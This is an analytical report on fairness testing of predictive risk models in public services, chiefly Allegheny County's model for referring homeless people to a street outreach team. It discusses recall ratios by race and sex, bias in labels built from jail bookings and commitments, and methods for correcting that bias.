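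Which comparison makes sense depends on who suffers from a mistake. If a judge uses a score to detain people, the worst mistake is a high score for someone who would not have offended. If an agency uses it to offer help, selecting the wrong person mostly wastes staff time, and the person who suffers is the one who needed help and didn't get it. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, make this argument about a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. The office wanted to prepare social-service plans for the 150 people most likely to face another misdemeanour case or booking within six months, so that prosecutors could offer services in place of punishment.

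Most measures that count the people a programme misses are of little use when places are scarce. About 18,000 people in the Los Angeles data had a new case or booking in six months, so a list of 150 misses more than 99% of them in every group, and the ratio of two groups' miss rates is always close to 1. In Allegheny County the composite missed 91.9% of non-White cases and 90.6% of White ones, a ratio of 1.01, although the ratio of recall was 0.86. Recall is also easy to interpret as the chance that a person who will have the event gets a place. The researchers link it to "equality of opportunity", a term from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his colleagues.

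In Los Angeles the model's recall was similar for Black and White people and much lower for Hispanic people. The researchers offered the office two remedies. One gave every group the same recall, and the other gave higher recall to groups with higher rates of repeat cases, to narrow the gap in those rates over time. Either would have cut precision from 72.7% to 70.7% if the list stayed at 150. The second remedy uses the records twice, to measure both recall and the rates of repeat cases.

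The researchers call bookings highly imperfect proxies for crime. They argue that this matters less in their project because a plan takes effect only if the person has a new case, so the recorded event is the one they want to predict. That argument is sound for Los Angeles, but it doesn't apply to an agency that uses bookings as a sign of illness.

### Race and sex in Allegheny County's results

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepts sensitivity ratios between 0.7 and 1.3 and gives no reason for those limits. The table compares the county's result for the composite with ratios calculated from the component models' recall figures in the county's appendix. The ranges are rough 95% intervals for the race ratio, also calculated from the county's percentages. The composite's interval is based on counting each of the 284 people on the lists once, because most appeared several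 times.

| Model | Recall, non-White | Recall, White | Ratio | Plausible range | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, any of the four events | 8.1% | 9.4% | 0.86 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.97 |
| Involuntary hospitalisation | 18.0% | 11.5% | 1.57 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.10 |
| Jail booking | 10.5% | 10.9% | 0.96 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Shelter or street-outreach contact | 24.6% | 32.1% | 0.77 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.88 |
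| Fatal overdose | 9.2% | 10.0% | 0.92 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.64 |

The composite passes on both race and sex. The gap by race is also small in numbers of people, since recall would have been equal if about 40 more of the 1,200 referrals had been non-White people who later had an event. The simple rule that the county used for comparison was closer to equality on race (0.93) but further from it on sex (0.89).

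The county reported figures for the component models but applied its band only to the composite. Two of the component ratios fall outside the band. The involuntary hospitalisation model identified a much larger share of the non-White people who had an upheld 302 than of the White people who had one. The overdose model identified a smaller share of the women who died than of the men, although this result is based on 9 women and 21 men. The shelter model's ratio of 0.77 is inside the band with White people as the reference group, but swapping the groups gives 1.305, which is just outside it.

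The 1.57 does not show that the referral list favours non-White people. Each component row covers one kind of event among the 1,000 people whom one model ranked highest out of all 531,269. The composite row covers any of the four events among people on monthly lists, which were drawn from homeless people who met the filters. The opposite gaps in the hospitalisation and shelter models may partly cancel out when the county adds the scores, but the county has not published each model's recall among the people eligible for the list.

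A single "non-White" category can also hide a failure. Black people made up 24.0% of the training population, people of other races 6.6%, and people with no race on record 6.3%. Suppose Black people made up four-fifths of the non-White cases, and recall was 6.5% for them and 14.5% for everyone else in the category. The combined recall would still be 8.1%, but the ratio for Black people would be 0.69, outside the band. In Los Angeles, merging Black and Hispanic people into one group would have obscured the gap that the researchers found.

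The county also reported its ratios without any measure of statistical uncertainty. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish two uses of a band like this one. An auditor who wants to certify a violation should show that even the low end of the plausible range for the disparity exceeds the limit, because a false accusation is harmful. An auditor who wants early warning can use a more sensitive test and accept more false alarms. On the rough ranges above, the hospitalisation ratio is on the border of a certified violation. The overdose ratio for women, with a range of about 0.3 to 1.4, is not enough to certify a violation but would justify a closer look. The composite's range includes both perfect equality and the edge of the band.

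### The gap in Johnson County

In Johnson County, Kansas, the test did find a large gap. Rodolfa and colleagues report in their paper on the outreach trial that, among people who returned to jail, the model was 50% more likely to have selected White people than non-White people. They could close the gap by using a separate cut-off for each group, without reducing precision.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes the method in detail. The researchers take a past cohort whose outcomes are known and rank each group's members by score. For each person, they calculate the recall the group would reach if its list stopped there. They then merge the lists from lowest to highest recall and take the first 500 people, the number the county could contact in four months. The number of people from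 each group among those 500 is the number of places that group gets in the next cohort.

Before the adjustment, the models the researchers would have chosen had recall 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people, depending on the year. Afterwards, the ratio of White to Black recall was close to 1. Across all the models they tried on one cohort, precision fell by an average of 0.0006. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the cohort, moved in the same direction but varied more. In three other projects, on housing inspections, school dropout and classroom fundraising, the loss of precision was also below one percentage point. The researchers suggest that the loss is small because, near the top of a ranking, people just below the cut-off are almost as likely to have the event as people just above it, so swapping some of them changes precision little. Precision might fall more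 in a programme with many more places.

Some critics object that separate cut-offs treat people with equal scores differently. In the Los Angeles paper, Rodolfa and colleagues reply that choosing a less accurate but more equal model also treats people differently, but less openly, because somebody loses a place that the more accurate model would have given them.

The result of a fairness test can also depend on which part of the risk ranking the outreach team recruits from. Near the top of its ranking, the Johnson County model separated people who returned to jail from people who did not about equally well in each group. Further down, it did worse for Black people than for White and Hispanic people. A county that moved its outreach to people at medium risk would therefore need to run the test again.

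### A test that passes

Suppose two groups each contain 100 people in need. Hospitals and police record an event for 60 of them in the first group and 30 in the second, and nobody without need has an event. The programme reaches 30 of the 60 people with recorded events in the first group and 15 of the 30 in the second. Recall against the records is 50% in both groups, so the ratio between the groups is 1. If the programme reaches none of the people whose need went unrecorded, recall against need is 30% in the first group and 15% in the second.

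The programme may reach some unrecorded people too, and the result depends heavily on how many.

| Share of unrecorded people in need whom the programme reaches | Recall against need, first group | Recall against need, second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 22% |
| 25% | 40% | 32.5% |
| 50%, the same as for recorded people | 50% | 50% |

The test gives the right answer only in the last row, which assumes that the programme finds people without a recorded event as easily as people with one. Allegheny County's hospitalisation model found more than a third of the cases among people with an earlier 302 and almost none among people without one. Someone whose crisis goes unrecorded this year probably has few records from earlier years as well, so the upper rows are more realistic.

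The same test can fail a programme that treats both groups alike. If the programme reaches 25 people in need in each group, all of them with recorded events, recall against need is 25% in both, but recall against the records is 42% in the first group and 83% in the second. An agency that used separate cut-offs to equalise recall against the records, keeping the same 50 places, would move about 8 places from the second group to the first. Recall against need, which had been equal, would then be about 33% in the first group and 17% in the second.

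Recorded events among people with no need also distort the test. In the example of the programme that passed, police might book another 30 people in the second group who are not in crisis, and the programme might select 24 of them because they have long jail records. Recall against the records in that group would then rise to 39 out of 60, or 65%, compared with 50% in the first group. The ratio would be 1.3, so the second group would appear to be favoured, although the programme would still reach people in need in that group half as often as in the first.

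The meaning of the 1.57 for involuntary hospitalisation depends on why Black patients are committed more often. The studies of involuntary admission could not rule out that doctors commit Black patients more readily than equally ill White patients. If they do, some of the extra recall may come from people who were less ill, but if illness explains the higher rate of commitment, the model does find more of the non-White people in crisis.

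### How much missing need would change the result

An agency that can't observe unrecorded need can still ask how much of it would overturn a finding. This is called sensitivity analysis, and Fogliato and colleagues worked it out for fairness tests in their paper on biased labels. Let R be the number of recorded cases in a group, S the number of those whom the model selected, and H the number of hidden cases, meaning people who had the true outcome but no record of it. If every recorded case is a true one, then

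S / (R + H) ≤ true recall ≤ (S + H) / (R + H).

True recall is at its lower limit if the model selected none of the hidden cases and at its upper limit if it selected all of them. It is higher than recorded recall only if the model selected hidden cases at a higher rate than recorded ones, which the researchers think unlikely.

The Allegheny County figures imply about 6,500 recorded cases among eligible non-White people over the 12 monthly lists, counting a person once for each month. The lists included 526 of these cases. If the records for White people are complete, H counts only the additional cases missing for non-White people. In that case, about 1,500 hidden cases, or 19% of all non-White cases, would lower the ratio from 0.86 to 0.7 if none of them were on a list.

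The lists might include some people whom the records miss, but the high precision that the county reports limits how many. Only 49 of the 575 non-White referrals had no recorded event. Even if all 49 were hidden cases, the ratio would reach 0.7 once the records missed 26%.

Recording gaps of this size do occur. In the police reports from 16 states, the arrest rate for aggravated assault was 29% lower for Black than for White offenders. But the gap is reversed for drug arrests, and if the records instead missed 14% more of the White cases, the true ratio would be 1. The county's passing result therefore depends on an untested assumption about recording. The calculation also treats every recorded event as a sign of need, which overstates how well a label such as a shelter stay indicates need.

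Some published findings are more fragile than this one. The court risk tool COMPAS had appeared to be well calibrated by race. Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail that test if 7% of the White defendants had reoffended without being caught, whatever their scores. If 4% had, it could pass or fail depending on who they were. The researchers also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, which appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. It would have passed a calibration test if as few as 6.9% of the White reoffenders had escaped arrest, provided they were spread across the scores in the right way. These are worst or best cases, and narrower assumptions about who escapes arrest would give narrower limits.

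Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this approach into a general method. Their program takes a fairness measure and a stated amount of error, and computes the most extreme values the measure could take. It reproduced the COMPAS limits and can handle people missing from the data. With labels wrong for up to 5% of people and another 5% missing, the limit for one model of income reached the largest value the measure allows.

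Across 14 standard datasets, comparisons of precision between groups were the most sensitive to wrong labels, and comparisons of recall were less so. Comparing the share of each group that a model selects was the most robust because it uses no outcome labels, but it is also the least informative about need. Of Allegheny County's 1,200 referrals, 48% were of non-White people, and judging whether that share was too low or too high requires a measure of need.

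Fawkes and colleagues also proved that recall against the records equals recall against need if, within each group, the chance that a true case gets recorded is unrelated to a person's features (the last row of the table above). For the non-White referrals, this condition could hold only if the records missed fewer than about 600 cases. With more missed cases, a model that found unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones would have filled more than the 49 places available.

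### Failures that the records reveal

A test against imperfect records can still reveal a bad model, particularly when the direction of the recording error is known. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, checked a model that a Californian health system uses to offer care management. It predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. Among 114,311 patients, the predictions were too low for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and multiracial patients compared with White patients, and for people in less healthy neighbourhoods. If poor access to care also keeps some of these patients out of hospital when they are ill, the model underestimates their need by more than the test found.

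The Johnson County gap needs no such assumption if the aim is to keep people out of jail. The register records that harm directly, and the model found a smaller share of the non-White people who would be jailed than of the White people. The gap is weaker evidence about mental illness, because the county has no measure of how ill the people in either group were. A comparison with recorded deaths also showed that the 2021 suicide model flagged a far smaller share of the visits followed by suicide among Black patients than among White patients.

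Agencies could also apply the test to groups not defined by race or sex. On Allegheny County's monthly lists, recall was 34.9% for people with a past 302 commitment and 4.4% for people without one, a ratio of 0.13. The county published both figures but did not treat the difference as a fairness issue. Some of the difference is surely justified, since a past commitment is a strong sign of illness, but it is far larger than any gap by race or sex.

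Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted one group's labels in the training data but kept the original labels for testing, so they could measure the damage. An agency that tests a model on later records from the same hospitals and police has no such clean labels.

Without a measure of the true target, a developer can at least check whether the model predicts something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for this. The developer names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target and one outcome that the model ought not to be predicting, such as race or a different condition. The test adjusts the scores to fit each outcome and compares the remaining errors. The model passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome clearly better than the unacceptable one. In Coston's admissions example, a model passed when the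 unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test can miss a valid model when the evidence is weak.

A county that uses jail bookings to identify mental illness could test its model by naming psychiatric emergency visits as the acceptable outcome and warrants for missed court dates as the unacceptable one. The test might show that the model mainly predicts contact with the courts, since the jail model in Allegheny County's housing tool predicted jail much better than psychiatric stays. It couldn't show that the model identifies equally ill people in each group at the same rate, because psychiatric visits also depend on who reaches a hospital.

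## Ways to reduce the bias

Setting a separate cut-off for each group equalises recall as measured against the records, and the Johnson County trial measured the benefit of outreach in recorded bookings and call-outs. An agency cannot learn from either method how many ill people its records miss. To estimate that number, it needs information from outside the records or must make an assumption instead.

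### Clinical assessment of a random sample

The most direct remedy is a better label. Clinicians could provide one by rating a random sample of people without seeing their records. Sampling from both the county's database and a street count would include people with no records.

The comparison of recording rates described earlier needs about 42 severely ill people with a past 302 and 42 without. By the county's figures, at most about 300 of the roughly 2,100 eligible homeless people have a past 302. If 30% of those and 10% of the rest are severely ill, clinicians would have to assess about 140 people with a past 302 and 420 without. At two hours to find and assess each person, this would take 1,120 hours, or about 30 weeks for one full-time clinician. The illness rates and the two hours are guesses, but the study looks feasible for a county, though not for a six-person team that also has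 clients to treat.

Eighty-four severely ill people are too few to train a model on. The overdose model had 338 deaths to learn from and still overestimated the risk. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that true labels for a group too small for training can still show which set of features works best. The county could also use the sample to measure what share of ill people the model identifies.

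Correcting individual scores would require assessing more people. In the earlier example, members of group B scored 0.155 although half of them were in crisis, because hospitals and police recorded only 30% of the group's crises. If clinicians found 40 severely ill people in group B and 12 of them had a recorded event, the group's true recording rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, and the corrected score anywhere from 0.32 to 0.93.

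People can refuse an assessment, and the people the outreach team wants to find are probably among the most likely to refuse. If 70 of 100 people agree and 14 of them are severely ill, the estimated rate is 20%. If half of the 30 who refused are also severely ill, the true rate is 29%. The sample also misses people who have no records and are sleeping on a friend's sofa on the night of the count. Clinicians also disagree, as the comparison of strict and lenient doctors showed, so two of them should rate some of the same people.

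Liu and colleagues warn that collecting extra data about people whom a system makes decisions about can raise serious privacy and consent issues. These issues are more serious here because some people in the sample may be too ill to consent. Providing care also conflicts with the research. A clinician who finds someone in a dangerous state has to offer help, and if the help works, the person may never have the hospitalisation or jail booking that the study would have counted. The study would then underestimate the recording rate.

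Buying more administrative data does not correct the bias. Ceccon and colleagues found that adding more members of an undercounted group to the training data can make the model less fair.

### Dropping features that mostly track recording

Under the earlier test for linear models, a developer drops a feature if its correlations with the label and with need have opposite signs among otherwise similar people.

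Arrest history is the obvious candidate for removal from the Allegheny County models. Court and jail records supply nearly half of the features in the jail model, 71 of 270 in the shelter model and 22 of 116 in the overdose model. These features include counts of each type of charge, the length of past jail stays and the amount of bail. A judge sets bail, and a long stay may only mean that someone couldn't pay it.

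If the county wants to predict jail because jail is a harm, it should keep whatever predicts jail. If it wants to find untreated illness, it could start by splitting arrest history into parts, since an assault charge, a drug possession charge and a warrant for a missed court date may relate to illness differently. It can use its own records to calculate how strongly each part predicts the label among people who are otherwise alike, but it needs the clinical sample to measure how each part relates to illness. Without a clinical sample, the county can simulate the illness under a range of assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did with offending, and see whether the choice of features changes.

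Overdose deaths also offer a rough check that needs no new data. Police don't decide who dies of an overdose, so if arrest history predicted only police attention, it would not predict these deaths. Precision and recall figures from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services imply that about 93 of the 338 people who died had a past jail booking. The jail booked 5,870 people from the training data in one year. If earlier years were similar, at most about 29,000 had a booking in the previous five years, and they died of overdoses at at least six times the rate of everyone else. Arrest history therefore does help predict danger, which is a reason not to drop all of it. The check is limited because an overdose is a sign of addiction more than of psychosis, time in jail may itself raise the risk by lowering drug tolerance, and the gap might shrink among people with the same treatment records.

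The county could then build the list with and without the doubtful features. If each version has 100 names and 70 appear on both, only the 30 names unique to each can make one list better than the other, so clinicians would need to assess 60 people rather than 130. Sixty may still be too few, because if 15 people in one group of 30 were severely ill and 9 in the other, chance could easily explain the difference. The county would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

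Dropping features doesn't correct bias in the label. A model trained to predict jail bookings without arrest history would still learn to do so from correlated features, such as shelter stays or addiction treatment.

### Why the records can't supply their own correction

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) explain in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* that the recording rate can't be worked out from the records without further assumptions, because a rare condition and a common condition that is seldom recorded can produce the same data.

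In the county's figures, 4.1% of eligible homeless people have an upheld 302 within a year. If only people in severe crisis are committed, this could mean that 8.2% have such a crisis and doctors commit half of them, or that 41% do and doctors commit a tenth. For any combination of features, doubling the estimated need and halving the estimated recording rate gives the same predictions for the label. More data would make the 4.1% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

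### Modelling illness and recording separately

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build a measurement model, which has one part for the true condition and another for how it comes to be recorded. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown (a prior), which can draw on outside figures, and updates that range with the data.

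The main example is diabetes in an American health survey, in which people reported whether a doctor had diagnosed them and also had their blood sugar measured. In the model, each person has a hidden severity that depends on features such as age, and they have diabetes if that severity is above zero. A doctor diagnoses it only if the severity is above a second, higher threshold, which is raised further for people without health insurance.

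The researchers could not estimate the margins from the diagnoses, so they set them using published estimates that about 14% of adults have diabetes, diagnosed or not, and that 16% of insured diabetics and 29% of uninsured diabetics are undiagnosed. On the model's severity scale, margins of about 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people reproduce those shares.

Ordinary models trained on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status as a feature made this worse for uninsured people. The measurement model's predictions closely matched the true rates in both groups. Although it learned only from the diagnoses, it did about as well as a model trained on the true disease status. Accuracy barely rose, from 85.8% to 86.2%, but the predicted probabilities improved, which matters if a clinic tests everyone above a set level of risk.

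The conditions were unusually good because the outside figures covered the same country and roughly the same years as the test data, and the model needed only three of them. For the street model, a developer would need to know the share of severely ill people with no recorded event, separately for each group, hospital area and type of history that affects recording. The clinical sample is the obvious source of these figures, so a measurement model is better for getting more out of a small sample than for avoiding the need to collect one.

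A second test used simulated arrests, in which heavier policing raises the chance of arrest. The measurement model predicted offending better than ordinary models with or without neighbourhood as a feature, and its errors were unrelated to how heavily police patrolled an area. But the researchers had centred its priors on the true values, which they knew because they had written the simulation. When they misstated the link between neighbourhood and offending, the errors again correlated with policing. They conclude that predictions of crime from arrests always depend on prior assumptions about crime. A county that uses jail bookings as a sign of illness depends on prior assumptions about illness in much the same way.

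Even so, writing the assumption down lets an agency vary it. The county could produce one list assuming that records capture 60% of a group's crises and another assuming 30%. It could approach people on both lists without deciding which figure is right, and reviewers could look more closely at people who appear on only one.

Correcting for race in this way means using race in the model. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that this may conflict with the American legal doctrine against treating people differently by race, but don't try to resolve the conflict.

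### Using an overall prevalence figure

Sometimes the only outside information is a total. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) studies a related problem, in which the outcome is missing for some people instead of wrongly set to 0. For example, a mammogram can find breast cancer only in women who are tested, and doctors tend to test women they are worried about for reasons that aren't recorded in the database.

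The model allows for such unrecorded reasons. It also uses the disease's prevalence in the whole population and assumes that some features affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease.

They applied it to 54,746 women aged up to about 45 in UK Biobank. Over ten years 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested had cancer. Without the prevalence figure, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical knowledge. The error came from the youngest women, who get tested only when something seems wrong. Setting prevalence at 2% removed the error. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer by then, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest.

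The result depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. A prevalence of 2% implies that about 1% of the untested women had cancer, whereas 3% would imply that 3% did and 1.5% that almost none did. Cancer registries can supply a dependable figure, but nobody keeps a register of untreated psychosis among people living on the street, and a national household survey would be a poor guide to how common it is.

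A correct total also doesn't show how need is divided between groups. In the earlier example, groups A and B each had 500 people in crisis, for a total of 1,000. The same total and the same records would fit 700 people in crisis in group A and 300 in group B, but then a larger share of group B's crises would have been recorded.

Shanmugam and Pierson's method compares how common a condition is in different groups without using any outside figure. It assumes that every recorded case is a true one, that everyone in a group who has the condition is equally likely to be recorded, and that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to. The chance of a record is then the chance of having the condition multiplied by the group's recording rate. The method estimates both factors up to an unknown multiplier, which cancels when one group's prevalence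 is divided by another's. The multiplier also doesn't change the order of individuals, so an agency that only wants a ranking could, in principle, do without the actual recording rates.

In simulations that used real hospital visits and invented diagnoses, the method recovered the ratio between groups more consistently than earlier ones. But all three assumptions look wrong for the street model. Jails book people who are not ill. A past 302 probably raises the chance of another record among equally ill people. Under the third assumption, if Black residents have more commitments than White residents with the same features, the method attributes the entire difference to recording, although the studies of involuntary admission could not rule out that Black patients arrive more severely ill. The method also needs symptoms as features, and the county mostly has counts of services.

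The researchers suggest checking whether an unrestricted model fits the records better and whether predictions are calibrated in every group. Failing either check shows that an assumption is wrong, but passing both doesn't show that every assumption is correct.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) keeps the same basic idea and proposes hidden Markov models, in which a person's true state changes over time and the records only partly reveal it.

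### Using the luck of the doctor

Random assignment of decision-makers can make up for some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the decision-maker as an instrument, something that affects the decision but has no other link to the outcome. Emergency doctors in Allegheny County come close to this, since patients are assigned to them largely by chance. A developer could use the differences between these doctors to estimate what a patient's label would have been under an average doctor, which would remove some of the noise from the label.

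The method works best when the decision reveals the true outcome, as testing a patient reveals whether they have a disease. Commitment does not give such a definite answer, although a diagnosis made later on the ward might. The method also cannot help with people who were never brought to an emergency department. Nearly all of the difference between Black and White commitment rates in the county arises before the examination, so a correction would matter most before that point.

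### Scoring people on experts' criteria

Dropping features requires a way to choose which ones to drop. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) instead ask experts which features should be in the model.

One study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and corrupted them, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. One model learned from text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. The embeddings predicted an applicant's gender almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.996). As the corruption grew, the share of women in the model's top fifth dropped almost to zero. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues first, the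 embeddings still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.81.

The alternative was a rubric of 396 items that the admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. A language model filled in the items for each applicant. Gender was much harder to predict from these features (AUC 0.62). Models trained on them showed almost no gender bias at any level of corruption, and their chosen cohorts had the most balanced mix of men and women and the highest true scores of all the methods tested. They predicted the original scores better than the embeddings did, though they predicted the corrupted scores less well.

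The researchers also corrupted the scores by raising those of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric could not hide this corruption because it included field of study, which the model learned to overvalue. As the corruption grew, the quality of the chosen applicants fell, eventually below that of applicants chosen by the model using embeddings.

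County records resemble this last experiment more than the first. The bias in a jail or 302 label depends on past bookings, past commitments and which hospital someone went to. Clinicians would probably include several of these in a rubric, because a history of crises does matter, and the trained model would then give them too much weight. University applicants also submit the same documents as one another, whereas the county has long files on some people and nothing on others.

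A rubric might do better with outreach workers' notes, which can mention untreated wounds, confused speech or refusal of food. The clinicians who helped design the Street Stabilization Team had already described the kind of person they were looking for, so much of the expert work needed for a rubric is done. The notes would still cover only people a worker had met, and would include any prejudice in the worker's descriptions. The rubric may be more useful as a form for the clinicians who assess the random sample, because it would then help to produce the label.

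### Referrals from people who know the street

One remedy, already used in Allegheny County, is to accept referrals that don't come from the model. Street medicine and outreach teams, a crisis centre, the city's community health office and a case meeting for people in jail can all refer people to the Street Stabilization Team, including those the model has left out. The county reasons that the model alone would favour people with more prominent administrative data, while providers alone would favour people with recent contact and established relationships.

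The county expects 60% to 70% of the people providers refer to be on the model's list too, but its report doesn't explain the basis for this forecast. If it is right, the model will miss 30% to 40% of the people whom frontline workers consider ill enough to refer, and probably a larger share of ill people whom no worker has met. The overlap would still be much higher than chance. The model lists 250 to 300 people a year out of at least 2,100 who are eligible, so if providers chose at random, at most about one in seven of their referrals would be on its list. Providers and the model may both be finding the sickest people, or just the people services know best, since a crisis worker usually meets a person during an event that is also recorded in the database.

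A second route into a programme can also widen a racial gap. The shorter questionnaire did so in the county's housing programme, where staff used it about twice as often for White applicants as for Black applicants. Provider referrals could do the same if outreach workers have closer ties with some groups than with others. The county could check by publishing these referrals by race and how many lead to enrolment.

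In the October 2025 review, outreach workers knew 19 of the 30 highest-scoring people and judged 10 of those 19 to be a fit. The review was small, and the county says it is not particularly well-powered. If the 19 are treated as a random sample, the true share of suitable people could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 76%. Nobody judged the other 11, so between 10 and 21 of the 30 could have been suitable. The workers also used administrative data in their judgements, so the review was not independent of the records that produced the scores.

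The county wrote that it would be worrying if the model agreed with the workers too much or too little. Too much agreement would mean the model was adding nobody new. The county set no limits for either, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the model.

The county would need judgements on about 96 people to estimate the share who are suitable to within 10 percentage points. In April 2026, before the launch, it went through the full list of 100 names with frontline workers in four meetings. It recorded the workers' comments in case notes, but its report doesn't include how many of the people they knew or how many they thought were suitable.
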